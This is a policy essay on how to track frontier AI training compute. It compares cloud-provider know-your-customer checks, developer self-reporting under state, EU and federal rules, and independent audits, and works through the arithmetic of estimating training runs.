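The bill never defines "customer", and section 22604 doesn't mention operators that train models on their own clusters. On an ordinary reading, a company is not its own customer, so Google would have had no duties under that section when it used its own chips. Its duties as a developer under section 22603 would have included writing a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down, getting yearly outside audits from 2026, and reporting safety incidents within 72 hours. But section 22603 doesn't require a log of compute use, so the bill would have left open the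 gap in usage records that Heim and colleagues had warned about.

Even for rented compute, the coverage was uneven. A cluster counted only if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16-bit precision, or about half as many at 8-bit. An operator with 40,000 H100s could have rented them out for a covered training run lasting three months and had no obligations under section 22604. The fines were also small, at most $50,000 for an operator's first violation, when a covered training run cost more than $100 million.

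### The turn towards foreign access

Since the veto, support for customer checks has continued, but mostly as a way to stop China from using American chips. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2026), published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, proposes six measures for regulating cloud companies, the fifth of which is KYC. Ramzanali worries about anonymous access to large amounts of compute, but does not ask providers to screen Google or Meta. He supports the 2024 Commerce proposal, which waives most of its requirements for American customers.

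Ramzanali's first measure would affect them more. He wanted Congress to make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, and to stop large cloud operators from also running AI models that depend on their infrastructure. Google's AI teams would then have to rent compute from a separate company, with a contract and an account, which would remove much of the difficulty over in-house use. But he argued for this on grounds of competition. Meta, which has no cloud business to sell, could presumably keep training on its own machines.

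A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied in *Issues in Science and Technology* in the spring of 2026. The reply, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, supports know-your-customer (KYC) checks because Chinese organisations have been renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. Its main example is Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

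In the reply, the fellow describes what providers already know about their largest customers as "informal awareness", which is no substitute for a duty to verify and report. This point also applies to domestic customers. Amazon may know a great deal about an American developer that rents thousands of chips, but an investigator can't count on finding that information unless Amazon has a duty to keep it in a standard form. The fellow doesn't extend the argument to domestic customers, though, and recommends KYC as a way to stop providers from serving "entities of concern".

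Congress has had the same priorities. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed by the time of the reply, would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. Even for foreign customers, voluntary reporting is much weaker than what Egan and Heim proposed.

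Commerce's chip-export rules also include customer checks, again aimed at foreign users. In January 2026 it began to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists KYC and remote-access safeguards among the conditions. Exporters must also name any intended remote users who are based, or have parent companies, in China, Russia or six other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The November 2026 rule requires reports from American companies, monthly according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), but these reports concern exports and wouldn't cover a training run within the United States.

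Current federal proposals have narrowed to foreign access. None would require providers to keep records on an American company's domestic training runs, and none specifically addresses in-house use. The revocation of Order 14110 also ended the federal reports that Heim and colleagues had wanted providers to validate. Ramzanali and the fellow who replied to him were writing about other problems, and neither argues that records on domestic users would be useless.

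### How many customers is a handful?

Egan and Heim answered the burden objection in 2023 by arguing that a threshold at GPT-4's size would capture only a handful of models, and so only a small number of customers at a few well-funded providers. Heim and colleagues made the same case in 2024, when they noted the criticism of Commerce's plan to identify all foreign customers and argued that a rule limited to frontier AI would avoid much of it.

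Egan and Heim recognised that the original count would go out of date. They expected the compute used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs would have grown by a factor of 9 to 80 by December 2026, and a threshold still fixed at GPT-4's size would cover many developers well behind the leaders. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because a developer may now be able to build a very capable model without crossing the threshold. Regular reviews could correct for both problems, but only if officials keep up with these changes.

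A threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, covers fewer customers. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach it, assuming the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. Using the H100's usual 16-bit rating, the number is closer to 38,000. Few customers could order even that many for a single training run.

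But a customer can also reach 10^26 operations slowly, by running about 9,400 H100s for a year at the same rate, and may be using them to answer chatbot questions rather than to train a model. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training, but they acknowledge that a provider can't always tell training from running finished models. If providers count all compute, the list will include big users of AI as well as developers. If they count only training, they have to do more work to separate it from each customer's other use.

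The number of customers above 10^26 operations a year is therefore probably in the dozens or low hundreds, which is manageable. The November export rule's threshold is much lower, at about 760 H100s, or a fiftieth of what a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes. Applying it to domestic customers would probably cover many mid-sized start-ups.

The objection is still weak at the higher threshold, mainly because the customers are so large. Renting that much compute costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so even if Egan and Heim's longer form took a week of staff time, the expense would be trivial. Including in-house users would add only a few more companies, all of them rich.

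Other drawbacks are harder to dismiss. A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers, which would have to share customer information to catch it. Egan and Heim warned that antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors, though they thought careful design or new legislation could solve the problem.

A large developer may also not want to tell its provider what the compute is for. If Meta rented from Google under this scheme, it would have to explain the purpose of its training run to a direct competitor, which would also watch for any change of plan. Meta could avoid that by reporting directly to the government.

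## The case for making the developer report instead

The government already knows who Meta and Google are, so it can ask them directly what they are training. On this view, the law should put duties on the few companies that build the most capable models, and not on compute providers. The duties would also apply when a developer uses its own machines, where there is no customer to screen.

American developers worked under a system like this for about a year. Most of the rules and bills current in December 2026 take the same approach, though few require developers to disclose how much compute they use.

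### Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

Alongside the reports on foreign training runs that it wanted from cloud companies, President Biden's Order 14110 made American developers report their own.

The domestic duty applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model powerful enough to threaten national security or public safety. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training, the physical and digital security around that training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.

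A second duty required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and capacity. It applied even if the cluster had no customers, so it covered the clusters that Google and Meta built for themselves. California's SB 1047 used the same speed threshold, but its duties applied only when a cluster had customers, so it did not cover those clusters.

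Officials could roughly check the two reports against each other. At a third of its top speed, a cluster at the threshold completes 10^26 operations in about five weeks. If a company declared three such clusters and no large training run all year, officials would have had good reason to ask what the clusters were doing. There might have been an innocent explanation, since the same chips also serve chatbot users and run small experiments. A company's capacity limits its total compute use but doesn't show how much went into any one model.

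In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports routine under the Defense Production Act, which the order had also relied on. Every quarter, a company would notify the Bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. Commerce thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

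With so few companies, the burden on industry would have been small, and officials could have followed up with each one. But the proposal included no inspections or audits. Officials could ask further questions, and wilfully refusing to answer is a crime under the Defense Production Act, though the maximum fine is only $10,000 and the maximum prison term is one year.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. His administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's other AI safety measures, as Axios noted in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Defense Production Act doesn't depend on Biden's order, so a president could probably restart the reports without Congress. Heim and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the Act could support them permanently.

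### State laws on frontier developers

The states have since filled part of the gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will assess and limit serious risks. These frameworks describe how a company behaves and may contain very little about its computers.

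California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Although coverage depends on compute, the law doesn't require developers to report how much they used, on which chips, or where. A company that publishes a framework under SB 53 reveals that it has crossed the threshold, but not by how much.

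SB 53 goes further by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how it protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft, including by insiders. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This matters for in-house compute because a model can do damage inside a company long before any customer sees it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. They must also give employees a confidential way to raise concerns, and can face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

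Nobody outside the company has to check any of this in advance. The framework must say how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks, but the law doesn't require an audit. California relies on employees to report problems, on the Attorney General to enforce the law, and on developers wanting to avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and large developers must file statements identifying themselves and their owners with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. New York will thus collect directly from developers some of the identity details that a cloud provider might have collected. It won't collect a log of compute use or require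 an outside audit.

### The European Union asks for the number

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what Order 14110 required. The Act, which calls a model's developer its "provider", presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation, including the compute, time and energy used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

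Developers of these models must protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which adds detail on insider threats and generally calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

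The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, so it can check a developer's account in a way that neither state can. But the duties apply only to models placed on the European market. A model that Google trained in Oregon and used only for its own research would probably fall outside them, however large it was.

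### Auditors by December 31

Federal oversight still relies mostly on agreements. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, describes Executive Order 14409 as a voluntary framework under which companies may hand over advanced models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In October 2026, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force began by telling the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

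On December 3 the task force and company leaders agreed that developers would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company that misses the deadline breaks no law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies also chose January dates for board reviews and for standards on control. The six are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Nvidia; Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

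Under the agreement, an outside auditor hired by the developer does the checking, rather than the developer's cloud supplier. The agreement's value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. An auditor asked to "monitor model safety" might read test results and interview staff without opening the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips. Such an audit could assess the model's behaviour very well but give no evidence of whether the company had trained another model that it didn't mention.

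### Three bills in Congress

Congress could make some of this compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three federal bills: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York duties would continue.

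Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

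A large developer would publish a framework covering, among other things, the security of its weights and how it decides whether to use a model internally. Unauthorised access to the weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was harmed. The framework provisions don't require the developer to state how much compute it used.

The July bill would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own framework. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that only very large developers would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. Other large developers could therefore pass their audits by following weak frameworks.

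Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on December 3. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create full licensing, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model, and independent verification organizations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that truly independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard. Requiring approval before release gives the government strong control over products but less over models that a company keeps for itself, unless the licence also covers internal use.

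The **SAFE AI** discussion draft would go further by having government evaluators work within AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet government standards. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the bill's three sponsors, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

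It is also the bill most relevant to compute, though indirectly. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision that would let CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input. A regulator can't enforce a limit on compute without knowing how much a company has used, so this power would probably lead to usage reports and to arguments over how to check them. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

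All three are far from becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11, including one that would require outside audits, had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it hasn't passed.

### What the bills leave to data centers

The bills mostly don't regulate data center operators. The July FRONTIER text defines 22 terms in its opening section, none of which is a data center operator or compute provider. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on operators in MONITOR or SAFE AI.

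The narrower proposals of 2026 follow the same pattern. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), whereas SB 1047 would have put a shutdown duty on cluster operators as well. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government compulsory access to frontier models, which King & Spalding describes as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licence. A separate policy framework from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) does call on data center operators to be transparent about their demand for electricity and water.

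Unexpectedly high electricity use at a data center would justify asking about its compute use, but a planning estimate filed with a county doesn't show whether the chips trained one very large model or answered a billion user questions.

### Regulating the company

Direct reporting duties can attach to models, as they largely did in SB 1047, or to companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for the company-based approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They wanted the law to regulate the conduct of the largest AI developers. It might cover companies whose total spending on AI research and development reaches a threshold such as $1 billion a year.

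The case for developer reporting begins with a weakness in training thresholds. The number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of what it can do, and it becomes a worse one as developers find more efficient methods or have models use more computation on each answer. Regulators could test capabilities directly, but they would usually get the results only after the model existed, which is late to impose duties on its developer. A company's research budget is easier to know in advance and less likely to shrink by accident.

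They also argued that many of the risks come from the organisation rather than from any single model. A developer may protect its weights badly, let a few employees use an unreleased system without supervision, or allow AI to do research that nobody reviews. A rule that applies to individual models takes effect only when a model qualifies, whereas a rule that applies to the company can cover its security and internal conduct all year round. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's management and controls as well as its individual loans.

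This reasoning fits known domestic developers well. They are easy to identify and obviously large, and the duties would apply whether they rented machines from a rival, borrowed them from an investor or built their own. FRONTIER reflects this reasoning, or at least similar thinking. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte praised the bill for linking coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, so that smaller innovators avoid needless red tape.

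A spending threshold could fail in two obvious ways. First, by design, it would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that the leading companies usually reach new capabilities first, but that is only a reason to regulate those companies first. Second, a company could move its AI work into affiliates that each fall below the threshold. FRONTIER addresses this by totaling revenue and spending across affiliates.

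However, the FRONTIER bill is only partly entity-based. A company's spending matters only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $20 billion a year but kept each model just under that threshold would not be a frontier developer. Whether the bill applies therefore depends on the developer's own count of operations.

### What would a provider add?

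The table compares the reporting these rules and bills would require from developers with what a provider's screening could add. "Screening" here includes usage records.

| | What developer reporting supplies | What provider screening would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | The company's name and ownership, mostly public already. New York will collect them from large developers. | Confirmation that whoever places the order acts for the company. |
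| **Amount of compute** | A figure for each covered model in the EU. Under SB 53, only the fact that a model exceeds 10^26 operations. | For rented compute, a separate record of chips and hours. For in-house compute, no separate record. |
| **Security** | The developer's policies for protecting weights, and reports of some breaches. | Facts about the provider's own buildings, hardware and networks, which the developer may not see. |
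| **Insider misuse** | Policies, summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports and staff complaints. | Account logs outside the developer's control, though they may not show why someone ran a job. |
| **Independent checking** | Audits, if the developer keeps to the White House accord or Congress passes a bill. EU officials can also investigate. | For rented compute, a second company's figures to compare with the developer's. |

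A compute provider can add almost no information about the developer's identity. The developer is usually the only party that knows enough to report on its own security and internal conduct. The provider can add the most about how much compute the developer uses, but only when the developer rents that compute.

### Checking the developer's own account

The main objection to developer reporting is that a company can leave things out, whether by lying, by making an honest mistake, or by using a convenient definition. Suppose a developer trains a model in four stages, counts only the first, and reports 8 × 10^25 operations. That total would be too low under FRONTIER, which also counts later training. But a regulator who had only the total would think the model was below the threshold.

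Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute were among the signatories of a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories welcomed companies' voluntary transparency but said it reached only as far as the companies allowed, and they wanted mandatory, independent audits. Representative Sara Jacobs was blunter, saying "No industry gets to police itself" when she announced the SAFE AI outline.

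Supporters of developer reporting can accept that self-reports need checking and still see no need for the cloud provider to do it. An auditor can verify the reports, as accountants verify a company's books, and can look at material that a provider shouldn't see, such as training code, test results and internal messages. A provider that rents out chips knows how busy they were, but an auditor with full access could also find out what they were used for. The argument is stronger for in-house compute, because the developer is the provider and its screening would be another self-report.

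The reply assumes that enough competent auditors exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank reviewing one blueprint for federal rules, noted that the plan relied on a private assessment industry that someone would have to build from scratch. It suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the job faster and more independently. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lends this some support by listing things that no private company can replicate, such as the government's access to classified intelligence. By contrast, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verification, expects a competitive market of verifiers to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules could, according to comments published by Capitol Releases.

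Either kind of auditor could check compute use if told to. FRONTIER's yearly audit would test whether a developer follows its framework, but the framework need not cover compute totals. To verify those totals, the auditor would need the scheduling logs, an inventory of the developer's chips and a list of any compute it rents. The auditor could then check whether the reported training runs, together with ordinary work, account for the hours the chips were in use.

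The natural evidence for rented compute is the cloud provider's invoices. The developer will have copies, but an auditor who doubts them will want to confirm them with the provider, much as a financial auditor writes to a client's bank. So the provider still has a small role. It has to keep accurate records long enough for an auditor to request them, though it doesn't have to screen Meta or judge what Meta is training.

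## Whether knowing the company means knowing its training runs

Outsiders know who the big developers are and can learn a fair amount about their data centers. But estimates of individual training runs depend heavily on guesses about how a company divides up its machines, so an auditor would still have use for logs and invoices.

### Chips, buildings and who uses them

Most of the good public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how much compute exists and who has it. Very large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, probably all or mostly for Anthropic. Another Amazon data center, in Mississippi, has the computing power of about 200,000 H100s. Anthropic probably uses it too, but Epoch AI is less sure that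 Anthropic is the only user.

Outsiders can also track suppliers' chip shipments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. All these numbers go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

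Working out who uses the chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates chip use at five AI labs, covering research, training and running finished models. The unit is the H100 equivalent, which compares each chip's top speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Lab | Compute at end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
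| **OpenAI** | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| **Anthropic** | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| **SpaceXAI** | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time. It gave the figures as electrical power, such as 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate based on that power was 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and its check against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave a similar 1.64 million. The two methods differed more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

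No such disclosure exists for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI starts from Google's fleet, about 5 million H100 equivalents, and assumes that roughly 70 percent of it was running. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind gets 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the rest. The range for Meta's lab is just as rough, because Meta also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements and doesn't publish the split, and Epoch AI calls its own range for that split "vibe-sy".

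So outsiders know more about OpenAI, which rents, than about the labs inside Google and Meta, the better-known companies. This is partly because OpenAI chose to publish its power figures, but renting also produces contracts and bills that reporters obtain. No outside company sends an invoice when Google moves chips between its own teams. The estimates also leave out Microsoft's and Amazon's own model-building teams, so they cover only two of the four known domestic developers.

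Even someone who knew a developer's exact total compute could infer little about a particular model. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and about half to serve users. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments instead of final training runs. Other labs show the same pattern.

### What companies publish about their models

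Developers used to tell the public more. Outsiders know that Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Meta released no technical report for its next flagship, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a yearly assessment, finds the same trend across the industry, with the average score falling from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and how people use the finished models.

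The average fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and raised the bar for several old ones. The 2025 edition also scored some companies, such as DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. The finding on training compute doesn't depend on the comparison with 2024. Google, Amazon and Meta were also asked about their training compute, and all three submitted their own reports for the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index covers 13 companies, not including Microsoft, and assesses one flagship model from each, so it has no information on models that a company keeps to itself.

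Some developers have since volunteered more. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, includes a measure of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. This is useful mainly because it shows that a developer can produce these figures. Anthropic is not required to keep disclosing them, nor is Meta required to start.

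### The arithmetic of a training run

Without a figure from the developer, an outsider has to estimate one. Compute accounting, in its simplest form, takes four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. In a large training run, utilization is well below 100 percent because chips sit idle while data arrives, other chips finish their work, or engineers replace broken parts.

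Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. It uses H100s with a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, at 34 percent utilization. Each chip then contributes:

989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Dividing 10^26 by that gives about 38,000 chips, while Heim and colleagues gave 60,000 for the same total, number of days and utilization. They may have assumed a slower chip, since 60,000 is correct for a peak of about 630 trillion operations a second, which doesn't match the H100's usual 16-bit rating. Even Nvidia's slower plug-in version of the H100, at about 756 trillion, would need only 50,000, so their figure may also include some rounding or a safety margin.

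Chip speed also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, at some cost in precision, and developers can train partly or wholly in either. The number of H100s needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days therefore varies a good deal:

| Utilization | Chips needed, 16-bit | Chips needed, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65,000 | 32,000 |
| 34% | 38,000 | 19,000 |
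| 50% | 26,000 | 13,000 |

An outsider has the opposite problem and must work out the number of operations from the number of chips. Suppose a regulator knows that a developer used 38,000 H100s on one model for exactly 90 days. The run took 5.8 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at 20 percent utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, but five times as many, 2.9 × 10^26, if they ran at 50 percent with 8-bit arithmetic. The regulator therefore can't tell from the chips and days alone whether the run passed a threshold of 10^26 operations.

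Regulators usually don't have an exact count of a company's chips, either. The interval for Google DeepMind in Epoch AI's table is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents wide, enough for 40 runs of 10^26 operations at once. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed one such run in about two days at 34 percent utilization. Reported spending doesn't narrow down the number of large runs much. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI relies on. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $165 million, so that budget would have covered about 25 of them, or two huge runs and many experiments.

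Someone with access to the machines can estimate compute much more accurately. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies the chips in a customer's account by an assumed utilization, from an empirical one based on measurements. Chips have counters that log the instructions they execute, and data centers track power use and traffic between machines. These measurements give only an upper bound for any single model, because the customer will have used some of the operations for other work.

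The developer can also estimate the number of operations in a training run without hardware data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. The developer knows how many there are of both. If its estimate is far from the total recorded by the machines' own counters, somebody has made a mistake or left something out.

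### Telling training from other work

The same chips are used to train models and to answer users' questions, so compute providers may try to tell the two uses apart by how the machines behave, which is called workload classification. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to stand out because it would keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little internet traffic.

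Some research on identifying computing jobs from technical measurements is encouraging. Researchers published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at an MIT computing center, and classifiers trained on that data reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing ten types of AI model. Studies of other heavy computing work reached similar accuracy, some using only power consumption.

Heim and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to commercial data centers. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so the jobs resembled one another more than real customers' would. A 5 percent error rate would also produce mostly false reports if the training runs that matter are rare. If a provider checks 1,000 large jobs and five are such runs, the classifier will wrongly flag about 50 of the others, and the regulator will get about ten false reports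 for every true one. Nobody in those studies was trying to fool the classifier, as a developer with something to hide would.

Changes in training since 2024 have probably made training runs harder to recognize. Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. A model also produces answers when it serves users, so much of the time the machines would look as if they were doing ordinary business.

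Google doesn't have this problem with its own machines. Its engineers know what each large job is for, because they had to request chips for it. A classifier would therefore mainly be useful there for spot-checking the purposes that teams had written down.

### Kaplan's figure

Outside estimates of training compute can rarely be compared with a developer's own figures. One chance came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

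Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, guessed that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, using 8-bit numbers. The next day, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, he revised his guess to 16-bit numbers and about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000. He also lowered his guess at the model's active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) from 650 billion to 450 billion, and at the training data from 120 tokens per parameter to 60.

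Under the rule of thumb, Nesov's old assumptions give 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^26 operations. His new ones give 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion, or about 7 × 10^25. None of the changes is outlandish, but together they move the estimate from three times the American threshold to well below it. The new numbers are still guesses, which Nesov adjusted to fit what Kaplan had disclosed.

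"Most" allows exceptions, and Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26. The statement is also about only one company, so it doesn't show that estimates for Google or Meta are too high.

Still, some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below 10^26 operations, which is awkward for the laws and bills that use that threshold to define frontier models. Anthropic would remain covered as long as one of its models is above the threshold, but a rival that reached the same level with efficient methods might never be covered. Such a rival would have plenty of hardware to use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the leading labs together had probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

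If lawmakers lowered the threshold, it would no longer apply to just a few famous companies. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,800 H100s for 90 days and costs around $17 million. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. In October 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks objected to a draft bill with that threshold because it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Epoch AI has concluded that regulators must either raise a compute threshold over time or cope with a large number of models. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute too, these forecasts may be somewhat high, but they would have to be far too high for a 10^25 rule to cover only a handful of models.

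Regular reviews of the threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed, would have to balance these two pressures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and combine it with other measures.

Kaplan's disclosure is a good argument for first-hand records, because people who follow the subject closely had been getting the compute figure wrong and only Anthropic could correct them. It also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is a reason to record other measures too. But it is a weak reason to keep no record of compute, since a regulator needs a reliable count to check whether a developer stayed under any compute threshold, even a poorly chosen one.

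Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed one such measure in November. Pachocki suggested that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Pretraining loss also doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Only the developer can measure the loss of an unreleased model, so this figure would also have to come from the developer's own records.

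### What comparable records would need

Even if Congress required large developers to keep records of their training runs, without common rules Google's and Anthropic's records would be hard to compare with each other or check against a compute provider's.

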